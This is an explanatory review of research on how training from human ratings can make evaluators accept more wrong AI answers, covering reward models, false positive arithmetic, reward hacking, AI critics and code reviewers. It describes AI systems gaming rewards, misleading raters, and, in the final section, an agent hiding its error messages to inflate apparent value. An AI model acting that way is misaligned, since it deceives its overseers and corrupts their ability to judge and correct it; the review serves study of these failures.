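# Evidence that training on human feedback makes evaluators accept more wrong AI answers

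## How human ratings train a model, and how an evaluator's errors are counted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers use it because many of the qualities they want in an answer, such as helpfulness or a sensible tone, are hard to write down as a formula but fairly easy for a person to recognise. By 2023 it had become the main method for preparing language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for release, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023).

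The method relies on people, called evaluators, to judge the model's outputs, and evaluators make mistakes. An evaluator with a few minutes to check an answer about a long text may accept a wrong one because it is well argued. If training then favours the answers that evaluators accepted, the model may produce wrong answers that are harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in question answering and programming. Assessing that claim requires knowing what score the training increases and which evaluator errors the researchers counted.

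### From ratings to a trained model

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Training requires a great many outputs, and paying a person to score each one would cost too much. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) avoided this cost by fitting a second model to a modest number of human judgments and using that model to score the outputs. The judgments were comparisons between two outputs, which people in some domains found easier to give than grades.

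The best-known early application to a general-purpose language model is OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers to prompts, then trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers, which gave them a starting model. For each prompt, a contractor then ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers provides 36 pairwise comparisons.

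From these pairs the researchers fitted a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Fitting it means minimising the average, over all pairs, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the contractor preferred, $y_l$ the other answer, $r$ the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference between two scores therefore stands for a predicted probability. Equal scores mean that a contractor is as likely to prefer one answer as the other; a lead of one point means a 73% chance of preference, and a lead of two points 88%. Truth appears nowhere in this formula, except in so far as the contractors noticed it and cared about it.

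In the last stage the starting model becomes the "policy", the usual term for the model in training. It answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization shifts the policy towards answers that score well. What the algorithm maximises is mainly the score minus a penalty:

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

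The fraction compares the answer's probability under the policy with its probability under the starting model. The penalty therefore grows as the policy drifts from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Developers want a penalty like this because the reward model was trained on a limited range of answers and may give meaningless scores outside it. No person rates answers during this stage, though developers can collect ratings of the new policy's answers and repeat the cycle.

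The reward model's score only roughly approximates human judgment, and people disagree about which answers are better. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Reward models trained on some contractors' comparisons predicted the other contractors' preferences about 70% of the time.

It worked all the same. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT models made up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. So training on ratings can make answers more accurate, and any claim that it makes matters worse has to be a claim about particular conditions. (Contractors also did the counting of made-up information, so that figure is only as good as their ability to spot it.)

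### Correctness, the human verdict and the training reward

Wen and colleagues separate three quantities that the word "reward" tends to blur.

The developers' actual goal is correct output. Researchers check whether an output is correct using a gold label, a trusted verdict from experts working without a time limit or, for a program, from a full suite of tests. Gold labels are usually too expensive to get for every output in training.

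The human verdict is what an ordinary evaluator decides, usually alone and in limited time. It is what most studies of model quality report.

The training reward is the automatic score used in place of a human verdict while the policy trains. In standard RLHF, the reward model produces this score.

A program might work on ordinary inputs but crash on an empty list. It would fail a full test suite, but an evaluator who tries only two ordinary inputs would accept it. A reward model trained on verdicts like that one will probably give the program a high score too, repeating the evaluator's error.

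The training reward can also differ from human judgments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether their reward model scored the improved version higher. When the edit also made the summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the largest reward model tested scored it higher only 63% of the time. The reward model was more biased toward longer summaries than the people whose judgments it was trained to imitate.

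Not all current training uses human ratings. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers RLHF alongside methods that replace the human with an AI judge and methods that reward only checkable results, such as a program that passes its unit tests. An AI judge has its own blind spots, which affect the training reward. A checkable result ties the reward more closely to correctness, but only for the part of the task that the check covers.

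### Approval, errors and false positives

Suppose evaluators mark each of a model's answers "correct" or "wrong", and researchers have a gold label for every answer. The approval rate is the share of all answers that evaluators call correct. The evaluation error rate is the share of all answers on which the evaluator's verdict differs from the gold label. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators call correct.

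Every approved answer is either a correct answer that the evaluators accepted or a wrong one that they accepted, so:

approval rate = (share correct × acceptance rate of correct answers) + (share wrong × false positive rate)

Fiedler (2026) states this identity for AI judges in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, and the arithmetic is the same for people. The evaluation error rate can be split the same way, by replacing the acceptance rate of correct answers with their rejection rate.

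In a hypothetical example, a model gives 100 answers, 50 of them correct. Evaluators accept 40 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones. After training on ratings, the model again gets 50 of 100 right, but evaluators accept 42 of the correct answers and 33 of the wrong ones. The approval rate rises from 60% to 75%.

A developer who sees only the approval rate will conclude that the model has improved, and it might have. Suppose instead that the evaluators judge as they did before, accepting 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, while the model now gets 87.5% of its answers right. Approval is again 75%, with 70 points from correct answers and 5 from wrong ones.

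| Per 100 answers | Before training | After: wrong answers more convincing | After: model really better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 50 | 87.5 |
| Correct answers accepted | 40 | 42 | 70 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 33 | 5 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Evaluation error rate | 30% | 41% | 22.5% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 66% | 40% |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 33% | 44% | 7% |

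No amount of extra data on approval will separate the last two columns. One needs gold labels, at least for a sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, make the point about AI judges, warning that reported improvements may reflect errors of judgment rather than better models. They recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, which amounts to solving the identity for the share correct:

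share correct = (approval rate − false positive rate) / (acceptance rate of correct answers − false positive rate)

With the evaluators' error rates after training, the formula gives (75 − 66) / (84 − 66), or 50%, which is correct. If the developer instead reuses error rates measured on the old model, the formula gives (75 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 87.5%. The developer would then conclude that the model had improved greatly, although it had not improved at all.

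Fiedler shows that reusing error rates in this way also goes wrong with real models. He compared two language models on biology questions, using AI judges. The denominator in the formula above measures how well a judge separates correct answers from wrong ones (at zero, the judge accepts both equally often). For one judge, it was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. In one such comparison, a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models ranked the better model as worse, with high apparent confidence. Training on ratings is likely to change the error rates too, because it changes the features of answers that evaluators respond to.

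The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept. It is easy to confuse with the last row of the table, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which depends heavily on how often the model is right. If evaluators accept 66% of wrong answers and 84% of correct ones, but the model is right 95% of the time, only about 4% of accepted answers are wrong. That 4% matters to someone who has to act on accepted answers, but the 66% is the relevant figure for judging whether wrong answers have become more convincing.

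The evaluation error rate is also an imperfect measure, because it can rise or fall without any change in evaluators' ability to judge. In the last column, it falls from 30% to 22.5% only because the model gives evaluators fewer wrong answers, which are the ones they find hard to judge.

Even the false positive rate can mislead if training changes which questions the model gets wrong. If training removes the obvious mistakes and leaves the subtle ones, the rate goes up because the remaining errors are harder to spot, although no wrong answer has become more convincing. Wen and colleagues therefore compute the rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

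### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law is commonly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." The idea goes back to a 1975 article on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. In RLHF, the measure is the reward model's score. A high score is a fair sign of a good answer when the answers haven't been optimised for it, but an algorithm that searches for high scores also finds answers that score well for other reasons.

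In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and then optimised policies against the smaller models. The large model's score for the policies' answers rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. For the simplest method, in which the policy writes many answers and the reward model picks the best, the large model's score followed the curve $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d$ measures the distance from the starting policy and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. This curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and then declines. No person judged any of these answers, so the experiment is evidence about one model imitating another.

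Reward hacking means raising the training reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Definitions differ on how much performance must suffer. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), who gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, require poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires performance below that of the starting model. A model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) met this stricter test. It was trained on yes/no legal questions with a reward for surface features of legal writing, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 7% as its reward steadily rose. The worked example above would fail the stricter test because correctness stays at 50%. It would still count as reward hacking for Wen and colleagues, who require only that the training reward rise while correctness does not.

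A policy can learn to fool a reward model without fooling people. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies with weaker and stronger optimisation against the same reward model, and had people compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, people liked them less and less while the predicted preference stayed high, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preferences. The policy had found weaknesses in the reward model that the labelers did not share, so they could reject the summaries. One reason to expect this is that the policy trains against the reward model's scores, not the judgments of the person who later evaluates its answers, so a trick that fools the reward model must also work on that person.

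Some tricks that fool the reward model should also fool human evaluators, because the reward model learned from human verdicts. If evaluators give too much credit to a confident argument, a reward model fitted to their verdicts will probably do so too, and a policy that exploits this tendency will mislead both. Casper and colleagues describe a case outside language, in which researchers used human ratings of two-dimensional images to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself in the raters' line of sight to the object instead of moving towards it, and the raters could not tell the difference from the images.

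## Errors that human reviewers miss and AI critics catch

A claim that training made evaluators accept more wrong answers needs a baseline, because evaluators miss errors even when nobody has trained a model to fool them. Researchers at OpenAI measured some of these misses while building AI critics, models that point out errors in another model's output to help an evaluator. Software engineers have measured others in code review, where someone checks a change to a program before it takes effect.

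### Planted flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues gave labelers a text of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words and a short summary of one aspect of it, such as the setting of a story. The labelers had to list every fault they could find in the summary. They had no time limit but were instructed to read only as much of the text as they needed.

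A model wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest. For some of the human-written summaries, the researchers asked the writer to mislead the reader with a flaw that would be hard to detect. The writer could later check whether a labeler had found it. Labelers working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, compared with 45% for labelers who also saw eight model-written critiques. The standard error on each figure is about five points.

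The critic in this experiment learned by imitating critiques written by people from the same pool as the labelers it was helping. It probably helped more by making the labelers thorough than by supplying knowledge they lacked.

Unaided labelers found at least one fault in 54% of model-written summaries, while labelers aided by AI critiques found at least one in 78%. With aid, the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale. This could just mean that people who read eight complaints will agree with some of them, so Saunders and colleagues asked the writers of the misleading summaries to judge the critiques of their own work. The writers considered 73% of the unaided labelers' critiques valid and 71% of the aided labelers', while the number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Aided labelers were therefore not much less discriminating, but they wrote more critiques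 in total, so the number of invalid ones must also have risen, from about 0.2 to about 0.4 per summary.

### Bugs that experienced contractors missed

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Their critic, CriticGPT, was from the same model family as GPT-4. It reviewed answers to programming requests from OpenAI's ChatGPT training data. The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who rated answers for that training.

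These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the programming language used in most of the answers, and took a median of about fifty minutes to review an answer. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. They could also decline a task, but did so only 4% of the time.

The researchers used two sets of faulty answers. For the first, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. The researchers asked them to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They didn't enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The second set contained answers with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and a rater had already caught and described.

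Inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder to spot, but they differ from the mistakes a model makes naturally. The naturally occurring bugs were easier to spot because the original raters had already found them. Neither set can therefore be used to measure how often people miss a model's natural mistakes, since the second set excludes every mistake those raters missed.

In one example, a program was supposed to open files only if they were inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir-old", would also pass. The code looks right and works on any ordinary test.

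CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted to write a critique. The paper's text describes this gap but gives no percentages. Other contractors compared critiques without knowing their source. On inserted bugs, they preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On naturally occurring bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. That preference also reflects style and general usefulness, so the 63% doesn't measure how many bugs CriticGPT caught.

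McAleese and colleagues read the human critiques to see why the contractors had done worse than the models. They thought the main reason was that contractors wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments, followed by gaps in specialist knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and then the difficulty of some bugs. None of these reasons depends on the answer being persuasive. The researchers also thought that people who would beat the models could surely be found, but they considered this group representative of OpenAI's experienced contractors.

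### Invented bugs and human-critic teams

AI critics also report bugs that do not exist. An evaluator who believes such a report will reject a correct answer, which raises the evaluation error rate just as accepting a wrong answer does. McAleese and colleagues found far more invented bugs and trivial complaints in model critiques than in human ones. CriticGPT produced fewer of them than ChatGPT, but the researchers still called the rate quite high.

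The two kinds of error are linked. A critique that makes more claims is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include a false one. The researchers controlled this with a search procedure that generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest total of

reward model's score + (bonus × number of passages flagged)

A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which catch more real errors but also report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues did not know which bonus size would help raters most. Finding out would have required collecting ratings and training a model separately for each size, which would have been very expensive.

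Having a person check the critique can also limit invented bugs. In the human-critic teams, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. They often kept or deleted comments and less often added their own. On naturally occurring bugs, the teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, with fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone. The teams' critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, so people improved them mainly by removing false claims. Contractors preferred the teams' critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time, about the same as the 63% for CriticGPT alone.

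Research on general-purpose AI reviewers also finds many comments of doubtful value. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4 with human reviewers on 240 pull requests (proposed changes to a program). The model suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as the human reviewers but found only 10% of the issues they had raised. About 40% of its additional comments pointed to meaningful problems. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the changes AI agents suggested, a significantly smaller share than for human suggestions. Some of the rejected suggestions may have been right, since developers also ignore valid advice.

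### Answers that raters had called flawless

The CriticGPT result most relevant to RLHF comes from real training data. McAleese and colleagues had the critic review a large number of ChatGPT answers, most of them not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic identified a problem, a contractor looked at the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

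The 24% covers only "flawless" answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, so the two figures do not show that critiques make people four times as good at finding errors. If the critic flagged a quarter of the "flawless" answers, 24% of those would be 6% of the whole, the same share that a second contractor downgraded without help. If it flagged half, the figure would be 12%. McAleese and colleagues do not report the share flagged. A fairer comparison would have given the same flagged answers to contractors who could not see the critiques. They might well have downgraded more than 6%, because the critic had already picked out the suspicious answers.

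CriticGPT sometimes invents problems, so its critiques may also have misled contractors into some of the downgrades. These answers had no gold labels to check the downgrades against. Saunders and colleagues used a judge who knew what the planted flaw was, but this study had no equivalent check.

Even with a generous allowance for this, the raters who supplied ChatGPT's training data had passed many answers with serious faults. McAleese and colleagues counted hundreds of errors. Reward models learn from ratings like these. The count does not give the raters' false positive rate, because it leaves out the wrong answers they correctly marked down.

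McAleese and colleagues were studying critics and did not test whether RLHF made the raters miss more errors, so their result is not evidence that it did. The answers came from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had already trained on human ratings, so that training might have contributed. Finding out would require giving the same raters answers from the model before that training and comparing how many errors they missed.

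### Can a critic trained on ratings be trusted?

CriticGPT was itself trained with RLHF, using contractors' ratings of critiques. It could therefore learn to describe bugs that sound plausible to contractors, whether or not they exist, just as a model trained with RLHF might learn to give answers that only sound correct. Models trained to win debates in front of a judge could similarly learn to make arguments that persuade the judge, whether or not they are true.

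The inserted bugs offer some protection because a contractor who has just planted a bug can easily tell whether a critique mentions it. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed with one another much more about whether a critique included a known bug than about its other qualities. They also trained critics without the inserted bugs, and these did far worse in automated tests that used GPT-4 in place of human raters. However, the inserted bugs don't help contractors judge a critique's other claims.

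For most of the project, the researchers assumed that catching more bugs would lead to more accurate ratings. They tested this directly on difficult programming problems. Contractors saw two solutions to the same problem, one that passed the full test suite and one that failed it, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not help them significantly. One possible reason is that the model had needed many attempts to solve problems this hard, while the critic got only one attempt at each critique.

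The researchers also assumed that better ratings would produce a better policy. They did not test this, because it would have required training models with and without critic assistance and comparing the results. They noted that the assumption could fail because critics might remove some human biases from the ratings but add new, consistent ones, and a policy trained on those ratings could get worse.

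### Human code review with AI help

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested whether experienced programmers can combine an AI's findings with their own to catch more issues than either would alone. They planted 48 issues in small Java and Python programs, then had each of 29 developers review programs with no help, with a review written by GPT-4, or with a review that pointed out every planted issue. The researchers wrote the last kind themselves but told developers it was automatic.

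Developers found a median of 50% of the planted issues, both when working alone and when given GPT-4's review. Those reviews already contained 42% of the issues on average, so the developers added little of their own. They concentrated on the lines the review had flagged and searched less elsewhere, and they kept an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 reported. When given a complete review, which listed every planted issue, they usually reported all of them. Neither kind of review saved them time.

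The benefit of a critic therefore depends heavily on how good it is. GPT-4's reviews found slightly fewer of the planted issues than an unaided developer and left the total unchanged, whereas CriticGPT, which caught more than its human partners, made their reviews more comprehensive. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after the person has submitted their own. (About two thirds or more of the planted issues made the code harder to maintain rather than making it behave wrongly, so the 50% is only a rough guide to how often people miss incorrect code.)

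In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people to accept or reject real changes to a program after seeing an AI's recommendation. Participants agreed with the AI 89% of the time when it also gave review comments. Adding detailed explanations beside the relevant lines raised their trust but not their agreement, perhaps because more detail gave them more to question. Everyone saw the AI's recommendation, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have judged the changes alone. But people who agree with an AI reviewer this often will probably accept most of its mistakes too.

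AI code reviewers have improved quickly. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,000 bugs from the history of open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change became part of the program and missed the other half, which people discovered later. The researchers gave AI reviewers the original changes without telling them there was a bug, and counted a success if one of the first five comments identified it. The best reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, found 80% of the bugs that people had caught and 64% of those they had missed. Overall it found 72%, compared with 48% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model five months older.

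Yang and colleagues also report that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, and people and the AI together catch 82%. The 50% comes from the benchmark's design, since half of its bugs are ones that people caught. The 82% is that half plus 64% of the other half. This figure is right only if people review just as carefully with the AI's comments in front of them, and Tufano and colleagues observed otherwise. The benchmark also doesn't penalize invented bugs, so a reviewer could add a false claim to every review and get the same score, provided the real bug stayed among the first five comments.

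On changes from two large company projects, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the system, the success rate dropped by up to 25.5%. AI reviewers are already heavily used in such settings. Trębacz's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* describes a system that reviews every internal pull request at OpenAI and gets 80% positive reactions. Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, warns that developers may rely on it too much. Positive reactions measure approval, so they are weak evidence of how many bugs the system misses.

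### Reviewers that name the defect and pass the patch

A bug benchmark measures whether a reviewer mentions a problem, not whether it rejects the faulty code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested whether three Claude 5.5 models reject faulty code: Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. They ran the test in November 2026. Shen and Zhang work for Trust My Bot, whose software puts every code change through an AI reviewer, and Wang is an independent researcher. The company has an interest in the subject, though the results do little to promote such reviewers.

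The models reviewed 90 patches, or proposed fixes, that AI agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's tests. The researchers classed 55 patches as wrong and 35 as correct, using stricter tests and a later recheck of the labels. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. The models could read the surrounding code and run their own tests.

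The reviewers accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong patches, depending on the model and effort setting. These are false positive rates in the sense used earlier, measured on wrong patches chosen because weaker tests had failed to catch them. Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, and rejected only 2 of the 35 correct patches at each setting. The researchers estimate that one in six Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests is wrong. If incoming patches were wrong at that rate, reviewing them with Opus at medium effort would cut the share of wrong patches among those accepted from 16.7% to 9.1%.

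Shen and colleagues then examined the reviewers' written feedback. Across all models and settings, reviewers accepted a wrong patch 290 times. They identified the defect that made the patch wrong in 111 of those reviews and partly identified it in another 64. Reviewers would have scored much higher if they had been judged on how often they mentioned the defect rather than on their verdicts.

Some of these verdicts may not have been mistakes. The stricter tests are based on the official fix and may check for behaviour that the original request did not require. A model classified 52 of the 55 wrong patches (the other three failed no test) and judged that the request did not require the tested behaviour in 32 cases, did require it in 6, and was unclear in 14. Opus at medium or high effort accepted 1 of the 6 patches where the behaviour was required. A reviewer may have noticed the behaviour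 and reasonably accepted the patch because nobody had asked for anything different. The classifier was another copy of Claude Opus 5.5, and no person checked its judgments, so the true false positive rate remains uncertain.

When the defect was real, though, the verdict did not reflect what the reviewer had found. A developer who read the feedback could still act on it, but a training process that used only the pass or fail verdict as its reward would favour the faulty patch, even though the review described the fault accurately.

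## Why random mistakes and consistent blind spots have different effects

Human reviewers and AI critics both accept some wrong answers. If an evaluator keeps missing the same kind of error, training on its verdicts rewards the policy for making that kind, which makes the remaining errors harder to catch. Random mistakes don't have this effect because the policy cannot learn to cause them.

### One round of selection, with two evaluators

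Suppose a model gives 100 answers: 50 correct, 40 obviously wrong and 10 subtly wrong. A simple form of training discards every answer the evaluator rejects and teaches the model to reproduce the remaining mix. RLHF uses graded scores and penalizes the model for drifting from its original behavior, but it also makes high-scoring answers more common.

Two possible evaluators both accept 80% of the correct answers. One makes random errors and accepts any wrong answer, obvious or subtle, 24% of the time. The other has a blind spot for subtly wrong answers, which look as good as correct ones. It accepts 80% of these (8 of 10) but only 10% of the obviously wrong answers (4 of 40). In total it accepts 12 of the 50 wrong answers, so its false positive rate is also 24%.

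Either way, 40 correct and 12 wrong answers survive. The trained model is right 40 times out of 52, or 77% of the time.

| Per 100 answers | Before training | After one round: random errors | After one round: blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 77 | 77 |
| Obviously wrong | 40 | 18 | 8 |
| Subtly wrong | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Approval rate | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 12 | 6 | 13 |
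| False positive rate | 24% | 24% | 57% |

When the evaluator's mistakes are random, the wrong answers that remain after training are no more convincing than the ones it rejected, so the false positive rate stays at 24%. Training with the evaluator that has a blind spot removes most of the obvious errors but few of the subtle ones, so subtle errors grow from a fifth of the wrong answers to two thirds, and the false positive rate rises to 57%. This evaluator approves 75% of the trained model's answers, compared with 67% for the evaluator that makes random mistakes, although accuracy is the same in both cases.

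The gap between the two cases widens with more training. With random errors, accuracy reaches 92% after two rounds and 97% after three. With the blind spot, it reaches 82% after two rounds and can never pass 83%, because the evaluator accepts subtly wrong answers exactly as often as correct ones, so one subtly wrong answer always remains for every five correct ones. The false positive rate climbs towards 80%.

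A slightly worse blind spot makes training harmful in the long run. If the evaluator accepts 90% of the subtly wrong answers because they sound better than correct ones, accuracy rises from 50% to a peak of 79% after two rounds and then declines. By the fourteenth round, it is below its starting level.

### A better model can have a higher false positive rate

The rise from 24% to 57% is mostly due to the model in that column giving fewer wrong answers, 23 per 100 instead of 50. The number of wrong answers the evaluator accepts barely changes, from 12 to 13 per 100. Someone who acts only on accepted answers is better off, because the share of those that are wrong falls from 23% to 18%.

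The evaluator has become a less useful safeguard, catching 43% of the model's mistakes instead of 76%, because the errors that were easiest to catch disappeared first. No individual answer has become more convincing.

A higher false positive rate is therefore weak evidence of harm unless we also know how accuracy changed. If accuracy stays flat, the benign explanation largely fails, because the model gives as many wrong answers as before and evaluators accept more of them. Wen and colleagues measured higher false positive rates without a matching gain in correctness, which is stronger evidence of harm than higher rates alone.

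They counted only questions the model got wrong both times. That count still includes questions where a subtle mistake replaced an obvious one, and it should, because a person who asks one of those questions has become more likely to accept a wrong answer.

### Random and systematic errors

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) defines this distinction precisely for verifiers, the automatic checkers used to train models. A verifier's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. It is systematic if its probability depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. The model being trained can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

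Random errors do less damage than a consistent blind spot. If a verifier gives 1 point for an answer it accepts and 0 for one it rejects, then with both evaluators above, correct answers earn on average 0.80 − 0.24 = 0.56 points more than wrong ones. This gap equals the denominator of Rogan and Gladen's correction, and it would be 1 for a perfect evaluator. Random errors shrink the gap equally for every wrong answer, which slows learning but still rewards correct answers more. With the blind spot, the 0.56 averages a gap of 0.70 between correct and obviously wrong answers and a gap of zero between correct and subtly wrong ones.

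For training to exploit a blind spot, the policy also has to be able to trigger it. *Checking the Checkers* calls a false positive "exploitable" only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. In the example, selection could amplify the subtle errors only because the model already made them in 10% of its answers.

Earlier experiments on verifier error mostly flipped verdicts at random, so their conclusions may not hold for blind spots. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) started with a perfect verifier for arithmetic problems and added simple trigger patterns that made it err consistently. Depending on the pattern, these errors could delay training, hold it at a suboptimal plateau or make it collapse. The plateau at 83% and the slow decline after the peak at 79% are simple versions of the last two outcomes.

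In RLHF, the errors in the policy's reward are mainly systematic, even if the human raters make many random ones. Fitting a reward model to thousands of comparisons averages out much of the raters' random error. The reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so any remaining mistakes are consistent. Some of these mistakes come from blind spots that the raters share, and only those mistakes are likely to make the policy's errors harder for people to catch.

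Collecting more ratings does not average out errors that tend in one direction, and even inconsistent raters can err that way. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined ratings of how harmful requests to an AI were, on a scale from 0 to 100. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded request for the same thing. The more consistent half of raters rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, whereas purely random inconsistency would have left the two averages about equal. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Harmfulness has no verified correct rating, so the data do not show which group was right. The ratings are also value judgments, and raters may be more consistent when they check facts or code.

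### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Some blind spots arise because the evaluator sees only part of what the AI did. For example, an AI agent may run hundreds of commands on a computer and show the user only a short log. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF favours in such cases.

In this model, the evaluator sees the log, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers logs that suggest better outcomes. Standard RLHF treats these preferences as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it favours the policy with the highest apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}$, which may not be the policy with the highest true value, $J$.

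For any course of events $s$, let $G(s)$ be its true value and $G_{\text{obs}}(s)$ the value the evaluator would expect after seeing the log. Lang and colleagues define two errors:

$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\; G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big) \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\; G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

$E^+$ is the overestimation error and $E^-$ the underestimation error. At least one of them is always zero, so $E^+ - E^-$ equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$. Averaging over everything a policy $\pi$ does gives

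$$\bar{E}^+(\pi) - \bar{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

They then define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with some reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent value.
- Overjustification: the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower true value. It gives the evaluator a more accurate picture, but at a real cost.

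Neither definition refers to intentions. A policy can show deceptive inflation without anything resembling a wish to deceive.

The theorem compares the policy that RLHF prefers with a truly optimal one. If the RLHF policy is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not have the highest apparent value, then the RLHF policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation above. Moving from the optimal policy to the RLHF policy raises apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers true value $J$, so the right side increases. The left side must also increase, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation counts as deceptive inflation because apparent value has risen, and less underestimation counts as overjustification because true value has fallen.

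### An agent that hides its error messages

In one of the paper's examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then install a toolkit called CUDA. Installing the driver is worth 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 points and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages during the CUDA installation, and a failure hidden this way subtracts 1 more point.

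Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator thinks the agent is as likely to have stopped there as to have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the error.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value | Apparent value | Overestimation error | Underestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Tries CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
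| Tries CUDA, errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

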